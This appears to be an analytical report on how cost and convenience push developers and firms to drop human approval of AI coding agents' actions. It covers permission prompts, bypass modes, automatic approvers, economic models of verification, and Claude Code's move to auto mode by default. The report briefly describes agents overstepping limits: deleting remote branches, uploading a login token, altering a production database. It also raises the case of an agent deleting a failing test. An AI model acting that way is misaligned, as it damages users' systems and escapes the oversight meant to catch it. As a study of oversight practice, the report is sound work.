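# Economic pressure to drop human review from AI agent workflows

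## What a human approval step does and what it costs

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software development, where products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can search a project, edit its files, run commands on the developer's own computer and publish the result. When vendors first shipped these products, the agent stopped before each step that might matter and waited for a person to say yes or no. This is called *action approval*, and it is still a common safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found action approval in 15.

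Human approval takes time and interrupts work. As models have come to seem reliable, users, vendors and employers have begun to drop the step or give it to another model.

### One task and five places to check it

Suppose a developer tells an agent that the test for a shop's billing page fails, and asks for a fix.

The developer can start by asking for a plan. Claude Code has a plan mode for this. Anthropic says that in this mode the agent normally reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, but doesn't edit the source code until the user approves. Misunderstandings are easy to correct at this stage. If the agent proposes to delete the test so that nothing fails, the developer finds out before any file has changed.

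Action approval starts when the agent begins work. The agent tries to run the tests, install a missing package, edit a file and look something up in a database. In the strictest setting, most of these steps trigger a *permission prompt*, a message that requests approval and usually shows the exact command. The developer sees one step at a time and can't see much of where the steps lead.

Between prompts, the developer can also watch the agent's running account of its work and stop it. How often developers do this depends on what counts as watching. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large company. They rarely monitored an agent as it ran, and instead gave it small tasks and looked at the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026)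 reports a survey of 203 developers a year later, in which 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Both findings would fit developers who only glance at the output while the agent runs.

In *code review*, someone reads the agent's finished changes before they are added to the version the whole team shares. The 17 interviewees discussed this check most. A developer who sends the work back for one correction may have to read all of it again, since the agent may have altered other places too.

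Logs come last. They can't stop an action, but they can show later what happened. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex internally, with logs of user prompts, approval decisions, command results and blocked network connections that its security team consults when an alert goes off. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited agent actions.

### Harm outside the finished code

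For much, but not all, of an agent's work, a careful reading of the finished code makes the earlier approvals largely redundant. Version control, the system that stores every earlier state of the code, records edits to files inside a project, so a reader can find them and undo them.

Other actions leave no such trace. Suppose the billing test fails because a database lacks a column. The agent adds the column using connection settings it finds in the project, but those settings belong to the live customer database. It then corrects one line of code. The reviewer reads that line, which is fine, and approves it. Any damage to the customers' records does not appear in the text under review.

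Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several such cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a production database. These actions were attempts to be helpful. A person who read each command before it ran would have had a chance to object, unlike someone who read only the resulting code.

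Developers also do not make up for carelessness at one check by taking more care at the other. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully read all or most of their agent's code. Of these, 61% said they often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the rest, which is not a statistically significant difference. These are self-reports, but each developer reported both habits, so it is hard to blame the result on careless respondents in general.

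### What decides when an agent stops

Few developers answer a prompt for literally every step, because several settings sit between the agent and the person.

An *allow rule* is a user's standing permission for an agent to run a type of command without asking. One of OpenAI's own rules lets Codex list and view proposed code changes, which is harmless because the command only reads. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, which limits the damage if a command is approved by mistake. Codex combines the two, so the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to act outside it.

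A *bypass mode* is a setting in which the agent runs without permission prompts. Anthropic calls this bypassPermissions and OpenAI calls it Full Access. An *automatic approver* is a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. It is the default for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code. Two error rates measure the performance of any approver, human or machine. The *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that it approves, and the *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks.

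### The price of a yes

The most visible drawback of an approval step is the time it takes the reviewer. In a laboratory study, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent through shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 247 seconds on average, of which people spent 32 seconds, about an eighth, confirming that the work so far was correct and another 22 locating errors. Real coding sessions can require far more confirmation. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to reorganise a login system can set off dozens of approval prompts, and a developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

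An approval step also leaves the agent idle, and the wait can be much longer than the time it takes to answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that surround a model and run its tools, and found that four wait indefinitely for approval. This avoids treating a user's silence as a refusal, but an unanswered prompt stalls the work for as long as the user is away or looking at another window. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who run several agents at once, typically three. Requests for clarification were among the signals they most reliably missed, and they would return to a session to find it stuck on a question. One called this "wasting my agent's time". A waiting model adds little expense, so the loss is delay, which matters only to someone who wants the result sooner.

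An approval step also disrupts concentration. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. Staying to watch felt like wasted time, but leaving broke up their attention. Eleven of the twelve switched to another work task, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. These people were waiting for the agent to work, whereas a permission prompt makes the agent wait for them. The two problems compound each other, because somebody who knows that a request may arrive at any moment can't settle into anything else.

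Approval steps also make some work impossible. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that approval requirements often rule out long background sessions, and that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page. OpenAI sells automated review as the remedy, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the arithmetic supports the claim. If an agent starts at six in the evening and first needs approval at ten past, and the developer returns at nine the next morning, the agent waits 14 hours and 50 minutes for an answer that takes 20 seconds.

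### A worked example

Ordinary daytime use is less extreme. The following figures are assumptions, not measurements, chosen to show which of the costs is large.

- One developer supervises one agent, which produces 60 prompts a day.
- Reading and answering a prompt carefully takes 20 seconds.
- 45 of the prompts arrive while the developer is watching. The other 15 arrive during other work, and each waits six minutes before the developer notices it.
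- After each of those 15, the developer needs two minutes to pick up the interrupted work.

Reading takes the developer 60 × 20 seconds, or 20 minutes, and picking up interrupted work takes 15 × 2 minutes, or 30 minutes, for a total of 50 minutes. The agent waits 20 minutes while the developer reads and 15 × 6 minutes, or 90 minutes, for the developer to notice its requests, for a total of 110 minutes.

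This comparison assumes that a user takes 5 seconds to skim a prompt and that an automatic approver also takes 5 seconds per action. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 of which would have interrupted a user who approved by hand. The automatic approver passed only 3 of those 720 on to the user. At that ratio, a user who would have seen 60 prompts a day would see one every four days.

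| How the developer handles prompts | Developer's time per day | Agent's waiting time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each one carefully | 50 min | 110 min |
| Skims each one | 35 min | 95 min |
| Leaves them to an automatic approver | under 1 min | about 5 min |
| Switches to a bypass mode | 0 | 0 |

Skimming approval prompts saves little time. It cuts the reading by three quarters, but most of the time is lost to the interruption, which is the same however carefully the person answers. People save much more time by stopping the prompts from reaching them. An automatic approver and a bypass mode save almost the same amount of time, but only the automatic approver still checks the agent's actions.

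Running more agents makes this worse. With three, the same developer gets 180 approval prompts in an eight-hour day, one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and just reading them takes an hour.

The table covers only costs, but a check can also save time. When Zhou and colleagues had people confirm at a few chosen points during a task, the task took 13.5% less time than when they confirmed only at the end, because they caught mistakes before the agent built on them. Almost all of the saving came from early errors, where it was about 29%. For late errors, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. The overall saving also depended on the agent making frequent errors, which occurred in six of every seven trials. With a more reliable agent, each confirmation would take about as long but prevent less rework, so on time alone the case for checking weakens as models improve. However,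 Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their time-based model excludes harms that rework cannot repair, such as a deleted database.

### Removal, handover and inattention

People who talk about the end of human review often run three different changes together.

One way to reduce human review is to remove the approval step, so that nobody has to approve an action that used to need it. Broad allow rules do this less visibly than bypass modes. Within OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users whose rules allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which amounts to permission to run nearly any program. Such rules also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no principled mechanism narrows it again.

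Another way to remove human review is handover, where the action still needs approval but a model gives it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the automatic approver in Codex, describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Handover may reduce safety for a developer who read every command carefully, but it adds a check for one who had been running in a bypass mode.

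The remaining change is inattention, where a person still answers the prompt but gives it less thought. Among the developers that Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed and 20.6% approved by default (the answers could overlap). A third had become less careful over time. Part of this is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Deadlines also contribute, and 31.8% paid less attention once the agent had performed reliably several times. Fatigue and trust are easy to confuse from outside, but fatigue would set in even if the agent were poor, whereas trust based on a good record might be reasonable.

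All three are forms of thinner oversight, meaning that a person checks fewer actions or gives less attention to each check. It is still unclear which of them is happening and on what scale, whether the cause is the models' good behaviour or mostly the burden of interruptions, and how much harm now gets through that a person would have stopped. Inattention is the hardest of the three to measure, because a prompt someone approved without reading leaves the same record as one they studied for a minute. A bypass mode shows up in a settings file, and an automatic approver leaves its decisions in a log.

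## When a worker gains by not checking: an economic model

A worker can stop checking an AI's output without being tired or careless. If mistakes are rare enough and checking takes effort, a worker who weighs the two correctly will decide that checking isn't worth it. The employer, who loses more from a mistake and feels less of the effort, may want the worker to keep checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. The worker in the model never tires and, in the basic version, knows exactly how often the AI fails, so any decline in checking comes from incentives alone.

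### The worker's two choices

The worker has one task and chooses two numbers. The first, d, is the probability of handing the task to the AI, from 0 (always do it by hand) to 1 (always delegate). The second, s, is how much effort the worker puts into checking the AI's result, also from 0 to 1.

Work by hand succeeds with probability p_w and costs the worker C_w in effort. The AI succeeds with probability p_a, at a running cost that Huang and colleagues usually set to zero. Checking costs C_v(s) and uncovers an error with probability φ(s), the *detection function*, so the worker's miss rate is 1 − φ(s). φ(s) is zero when s is zero and rises with diminishing returns, because the obvious mistakes are the easiest to find. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, again at cost C_w and with success probability p_w. The worker never rejects a correct result, so the model has no false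 blocks.

A task can succeed because the worker did it by hand, because the AI got it right, or because the AI got it wrong and the worker caught and repaired the error. Adding these up gives the overall chance of success:

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The worker gains b from a success, loses l from a failure, and bears all the effort. The employer's own gain and loss are usually larger, and it counts only a fraction ξ of the worker's effort against its payoff. But the worker picks d and s, and the employer judges only the outcome.

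Code review matches the model most closely because the worker inspects a finished result. At a permission prompt, the worker has much the same choice between reading the command carefully and just approving it.

### What checking is worth

Huang and colleagues call the worker's net gain from checking the verification surplus:

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a)[(b + l)p_w − C_w]φ(s) − C_v(s)

Checking can help only when the AI has made an error, which happens with probability 1 − p_a. The term in square brackets is the value of finding that error. Redoing the task costs C_w and succeeds with probability p_w. Success is worth b + l because the worker gains b and avoids losing l. Multiplying by φ(s) accounts for the chance of missing the error. The last term is the cost of checking, which the worker incurs on every delegated task, even when the AI got it right.

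The AI's reliability enters the model only through its error rate, 1 − p_a. If that rate falls from 35% to 5%, any given amount of checking brings a seventh of the benefit but takes the same effort. So the worker checks less, until the last bit of effort is worth it again, or stops checking altogether.

### A worked example

With the paper's default values, we can see how fast this happens. The worker has b = 8, l = 6 and p_w = 0.75. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and counts 30% of the worker's effort. Checking costs C_v(s) = s. Working by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β measures the worker's efficiency. The detection function is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α measures skill at checking. In this example, the worker has α = 1 and β = 0.5. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a workplace.

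For this worker C_w is 2.5, so finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The surplus becomes

Φ(s) = 8(1 − p_a) × 2s/(1 + 2s) − s

Setting the slope of the worker's payoff to zero gives (1 + 2s)² = 16(1 − p_a), so the worker chooses effort s = 2√(1 − p_a) − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. For the employer, finding an error is worth 26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 18.75, and each unit of effort reduces its payoff by only 0.3. The employer would therefore choose s = (√(125(1 − p_a)) − 1)/2, up to the maximum of 1.

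| AI reliability | Worker's effort | Effort the employer would want | Undetected errors | Undetected errors if the employer chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 14.8% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 0.39 | 1.00 | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 1.00 | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 0 | 0.75 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0 | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The worker's effort reaches zero at 93.75% reliability. Above that, the worker accepts everything unread, although the employer would still want quite careful checks at 95%.

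But undetected errors fall in every row, so less checking is not by itself a loss. The employer's payoff rises from 8.5 at 65% reliability to 12.7 at 95%. It would have been 13.0 at 95% if the worker had checked as the employer wanted, so the missing checks lower the payoff by about 0.3, compared with a gain of 4.2 from the better AI. Above 99.2% reliability, even the employer would prefer no checking.

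The pattern resembles the trust in reliable agents that some developers reported to Salerno and colleagues, but self-reports can't show whether those developers had judged the odds correctly. The only data Huang and colleagues fitted the model to were 38 chest X-ray cases read by a single clinician. That fit doesn't settle the question either, because they worked out the clinician's payoffs by assuming that the clinician had checked optimally.

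### Sudden switches

The worker in the table delegates throughout, but others do not. Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice is always all or nothing: a worker does the task by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. A small change in the worker's skill or in the AI can move a worker from one option to another.

Because a worker can gain by not checking, a more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose a worker is fast at the job (β = 0.8) but poor at checking (α = 0.1). When the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time, which gives the employer a payoff of 7.2. When the AI is right 70% of the time, the worker delegates without checking. Success drops to 70% and the employer's payoff to 6.2, below the minimum of 6.4 set by Huang and colleagues. An equally fast worker who is good at checking (α = 0.9)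 delegates to the same AI and checks its work, which gives the employer a payoff of 9.2.

Improving the worker can also hurt the employer. At 65% reliability, a worker with β = 0.8 switches from manual work to checked delegation once α passes about 0.35. The switch benefits the worker but lowers the employer's payoff from 7.2 to 7.0.

These losses occur only when the AI is worse at the task than the person. Once the agent is more reliable than the developer, delegating without checking can't lower the success rate, and only the milder shortfall in the table remains. Time pressure widens the range of losses, however. When Huang and colleagues capped the time and attention available, some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer had enough to do so, and delegated without checking instead.

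### Misjudged errors and unequal errors

Real workers don't know p_a. In one extension, Huang and colleagues let the worker's belief about the AI's reliability differ from the truth. When the true value was 65% and workers believed it was 70%, more of them delegated when they shouldn't have, and quality fell for more of them. When they believed it was 60%, more of them worked by hand, which reduced both the harm and the benefit of having the AI.

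In the worked example, the AI is right 85% of the time, but the worker believes the figure is 95% and so checks nothing. This leaves an undetected error in 15% of results, slightly more than the 14.8% when the AI was only 65% reliable and the worker knew it. Overconfidence cancels the benefit of a 20-percentage-point improvement in reliability, and it is hard to correct because someone who doesn't check rarely sees the mistakes.

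The assumption that all errors are equally bad matters more for agents. Huang and colleagues consider partly right results and tasks of varying difficulty, but the amounts at stake stay the same from task to task, so the model has no rare disasters. As reliability rises from 65% to 95%, the share of undetected errors falls to about a third of its earlier level. If the remaining errors are on average more than three times as harmful, total harm rises. Deleting a customer database can easily do more than three times as much harm as mislabelling a button.

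A worker who can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous might check only those. At 95% reliability, some checking would become worthwhile if the worker's own loss from failure rose from 6 to just under 9. At 99%, that loss would have to exceed 62. So selective checking requires a worker who can recognise the dangerous tasks and would lose a lot if one failed.

### Paying people to check

An employer could try to give the worker more to gain or lose. Huang and colleagues found that giving workers one unit of the employer's gain from success improved results for some workers and worsened them for others. For the worker in the example, this transfer raises the point at which checking stops from 93.75% to only 94.3%. For the worker to want exactly what the employer wants, b + l would have to rise from 14 to about 87, over three times the employer's own stake, because the worker feels all of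 the effort and the employer only 30% of it.

The employer could also pay workers directly for checking. In the paper, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort led more workers to check. In the example, the same reward moves the reliability at which the worker stops checking to 95%. Getting the worker to the employer's preferred effort at that reliability would take a reward of about 0.87 per unit, or 0.65 in total. That is roughly twice what the employer gains from the extra checks, so an employer who did the calculation would settle for less checking. The employer would also need a way to observe effort, which a log of approvals doesn't provide.

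Paying for accurate results instead runs into what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, motivating people to oversee AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people making an effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. With a fixed reward per correct result, this pay grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate.

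Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately corrupt a small share of the AI's results and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. In their simple example, the chance of catching an error equals the worker's effort e, which costs the worker e²/2. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 10 per correct result when the AI errs 5% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. If the employer instead corrupts 5% of the results and pays 10 for each correction, the worker makes the same effort and the employer pays an expected 0.25 per task, however good the AI is.

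The impossibility result assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can withhold a reward but never impose a fine. A salaried developer can lose a job, though, which is a kind of penalty. Planted errors also have to look like real ones, or people will learn to spot the tests. If the planted error is a dangerous-looking command in an agent's work, it has to do nothing when the developer approves it.

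*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planted errors, as well as dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping the overseer separate from whoever benefits from approval. A developer who approves their own agent's actions does not meet the last condition, since each approval brings their task closer to done.

### Skill that fades

Huang and colleagues analyse a single decision and hold the worker's skill fixed, but over months, decisions about checking and skill probably affect each other. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from the AI's failures and forget when they aren't working cases themselves. The share of cases that people must work to keep their skill constant is γ/(λπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, λ the speed of learning and γ the speed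 of forgetting. If the speeds are equal, that share is 74% when the AI fails 35% of the time and 95% when it fails 5% of the time. The paper puts the share for radiologists at more than nine cases in ten.

This assumes that people learn nothing from checking correct output. *The Institutional Window* relaxes that assumption and finds that the effect persists unless checking a correct result teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. The size of the effect is unknown for developers, who may also keep their skills up on other work. But losing skill at checking makes workers stop checking at a lower reliability. If the worker in the example loses half their skill, so that α falls from 1 to 0.5, they stop checking at a reliability of 87.5% instead of 93.75%.

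### Firms that deploy unchecked work

Just as a worker who skips a check passes part of the resulting loss to the employer, a firm that skips one passes part of it to customers and strangers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will increasingly skip checks because the cost of getting work done is falling much faster than the cost of checking it.

Each task has an index i from 0 to 1, with higher values for tasks that are harder to automate. In the simplified version of the model, automating task i costs i/K, where K stands for computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. Checking it costs w·t/S, where w is the reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's experience, and t is the time until the truth about the result is known. A firm automates a task when that costs less than the wage, and can afford to check it when checking costs less than some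 budget B. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of checking.

Suppose a firm can afford to check the easier half of its tasks. When agents can do the easiest 30%, people can check all of the agents' work. After K doubles, agents can do 60%, and a sixth of their work is too expensive to check. After K doubles again, agents can do every task, and half of their work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because agents take over the routine work on which junior staff used to become experienced reviewers.

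This argument depends heavily on the delay t. A failed test shows up in seconds, while damage to a customer database may go unnoticed until somebody complains. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because, they argue, the reviewer is answerable for the result until then. That is reasonable when the reviewer guarantees the outcome, but it overstates the cost of a check alone. A developer who reads a command for 20 seconds and approves it has not usually promised to pay for any damage it causes.

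The firm then chooses how much to spend on checking so as to minimise the sum of that spending and the part of the harm from unchecked work that it has to pay for. Catalini and colleagues measure this harm as (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L, where L is the amount of work agents do, s_v is the share of it that people verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions. The firm spends more on checking when it is liable for more of the harm or runs more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned. That last result matches the worker's behaviour in Huang and colleagues' model.

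In an invented example, a review costs $200 and would catch 80% of failures. One update in a hundred fails, and each failure does $50,000 of damage, so the review prevents $400 of expected harm. If the firm bears 30% of the damage, the review saves it only $120, so it gains $80 by skipping the review, while everyone else loses $280. The review would save the firm money if it bore more than half the damage, which is why Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance. But if only one update in 250 failed, the review would prevent just $160 of expected harm, and skipping it would be better for society as a whole.

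The share of the harm that falls on outsiders varies widely. A firm bears most of the loss when its agent deletes the firm's own records, and refunds and lost customers shift some of the rest back to it. Catalini and colleagues also understate the value of unchecked work. In their production equation, only verified agent work adds to output, but 95% of the unread results in the worked example above were correct. Their finding that checking falls to a minimum when firms face no liability comes from a simplified version of the firm's problem that leaves out revenue. A firm whose customers pay more for software that works has a reason to check even if it faces no liability.

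### Cheaper checks

The case for a growing shortage of checking weakens if the cost of checking falls. In the worked example, halving the cost of effort raises the reliability at which the worker stops checking from 93.75% to 96.9%. If the cost fell as fast as the error rate, the worker would never cut back on checking.

Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, are easy to verify, and they expect better monitoring tools to lower the cost of checking. However, they reclassify a check as execution once a machine can measure it, as with a software test, so human checking stays scarce partly by definition.

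They are more doubtful about using one AI to check another. It costs little, but a checker built like the agent may share its blind spots, so that a firm approves more work and trusts it more, with less reason to. They represent this with a penalty that they assume is large but do not estimate, although its size matters. If an agent errs 5% of the time and the checker misses a fifth of those errors, 1% of results contain an undetected error. If shared blind spots raise the checker's miss rate to four fifths, 4% do. That is still below the 5% left by the worker in the example, who has stopped checking at this level of reliability.

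## Claude Code: from approving each action to automatic approval by default

At the start of 2026, Claude Code's default settings required developers to approve every file edit and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). By October, developers using the default settings saw far fewer permission prompts because an automatic approver handled requests instead. Anthropic first offered this arrangement, called *auto mode*, in March, and by the end of September it was the default for nearly all interactive use of Claude Code.

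Most of the figures on this change come from Anthropic, which sells the product and decides what to publish. Outsiders can't see the same logs, so they can't easily check the figures or produce their own.

### From an option to a default

Before March, developers who found the prompts too slow could write allow rules or start the program with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" flag, which turned on bypass mode. Anthropic warned against using the flag outside isolated environments.

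On March 24, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic approver as a middle course. Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers, and each developer had to switch it on. An administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments because the approver might let some risky actions through.

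Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) then announced auto mode for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic declared it generally available on July 10. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a release that day that opened it further to those cloud customers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, announced that from August 14 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless someone had chosen otherwise. Enterprise, API and cloud customers would keep manual approval for the time being so their administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them over "in the coming month" but took about seven weeks. Its changelog and documentation describe the later steps.

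| Where the session runs | Who approves if nobody changes the settings | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | Automatic approver | August 14 |
| Claude Code through outside cloud providers | Automatic approver | September 25 |
| Claude Code on Enterprise plans and the API | Automatic approver | September 28 |
| Claude Code in organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | The user | No change |
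| Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Automatic approver | Late October, as announced on October 22 |
| Claude apps on Enterprise plans | The user, until Anthropic has notified administrators | No date announced |

These defaults cover sessions with a person at the screen. Developers also run Claude Code from scripts, where nobody can answer an approval prompt. On September 29 Anthropic made auto mode the default for some of those runs too, mainly for customers of outside cloud providers, and on October 16 it reversed the change. Scripted runs now start in manual mode unless the script's author chooses another mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed approval unless the author has permitted it in advance.

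Administrators can still forbid auto mode throughout an organisation or set a different starting mode. Team and Enterprise customers can also turn off the equivalent setting in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In both products, automatic approval is available unless an administrator disables it.

### What users did while prompts were the default

Many users had already cut back on approvals before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

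Anthropic reads this gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust". The rise might also reflect which users kept using the product. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start. Anthropic adds that some users may just have needed time to configure the product to their taste.

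The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong, and argues that "effective oversight doesn't require approving every action".

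That is a fair point, but interruptions and approvals serve different purposes. Someone who answers every approval prompt can correct the agent there, so switching the prompts off would by itself cause some of the extra interruptions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had got what they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Most of these interruptions were to steer the agent's work. A user can stop a harmful action by interrupting only if they are watching and the action takes long enough to stop. A command that empties a database table can finish before anyone has read it.

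The longest turns also grew longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted nearly 25 minutes or more. By early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

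At Anthropic, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This pattern could reflect employees trusting the agent more or the agent getting stuck less often, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

It also looked at agents that other companies build on Anthropic's API. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, compared with 67% in the most complex. People therefore seem to supervise the most complex tasks least, although mistakes in them are the hardest to spot. However, Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't see any review outside the recorded exchange.

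### Ninety-seven per cent

By August, Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but only 61% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber discusses an earlier figure of 93% for prompts. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts to suggest that many users click through by reflex.

They may well do so, but an approval rate can't show it. Suppose one prompt in 200 is for a dangerous action. A developer who reads every prompt carefully and rejects only the dangerous ones will still approve 99.5%. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. In its February study, it judged only 0.8% of actions on the API to be irreversible, though that figure covers a different group of users.

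The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better one, and people have preferences about plans that they don't have about commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Permission prompts are about execution decisions, which users have mostly handed over to Claude. To find out whether users read the prompts, somebody has to plant a dangerous one. Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time.

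The 97% also leaves out the least patient users, because a session in bypass mode produces hardly any prompts to approve. The settings files give a better idea of how many people had left. As of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell command.
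- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of the allow rules amounted to a bypass mode. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and "another 43%" allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with an allow rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had granted such broad access; if they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all users had.

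This is the strongest part of Anthropic's usage data. It records people's settings rather than their thinking, and it shows that manual approval was already failing as a universal safeguard. It can't show how carefully the users who kept manual approval read the prompts. Some of them may have kept the prompts because they valued them.

Under manual approval, the users best able to judge a command probably had the most reason to switch off the prompts. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each user instruction set off about ten actions on average. The figure was about five for users whom Claude rated as novices at the task and about twelve for those it rated as experts. Not every action triggers a prompt, but experts would tend to get the most prompts per instruction.

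### Whom a default moves

Although the technology was much the same, the August change was more important than the March one because it made automatic approval the default, which also applies to people who never open the settings. Before that, people had to mind the prompts enough to look for the setting and switch it on.

The new default changed the mode for people who had not set a preference, most of whom had been seeing approval prompts. A command-line flag or a saved preference takes priority over the default when a session starts. Someone who always launches Claude Code in bypass mode therefore still gets it, as does someone who saved it as a preference, although Anthropic may ask the latter once whether they want to switch. So the new default did not by itself add a check to the 25% of sessions that had none.

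Auto mode removes a human check for developers who read the permission prompts. For developers who had written a rule allowing every Python command, it adds an automatic check, because it suspends rules that broad and sends the commands to the approver. Both groups may be large. Whether the change made the average session safer depends on their relative size and on how well the first group reviewed the prompts, and Anthropic gives neither figure for the users it moved to auto mode.

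In the February study, beginners still approved some actions manually in about 80% of their sessions, and they gave this up gradually as they gained experience. Beginners now start with automatic approval by default. This may matter little, since they often can't tell whether a command is dangerous. But people who answer prompts for a few weeks at least see which commands an agent tends to run, and nobody seems to have measured whether they supervise better later.

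A user who knows that auto mode is on can leave it with a single key press, and Claude Code shows a notice the first time. However, the design favors auto mode. In manual mode, a prompt about a shell command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and when a user approves a plan, the first option is usually to carry it out in auto mode.

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. In February, Anthropic had described such stops as "an important kind of oversight". Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. An approver that blocks dangerous commands doesn't replace those questions, because a harmless command can still be part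 of the wrong solution.

### What Anthropic gains

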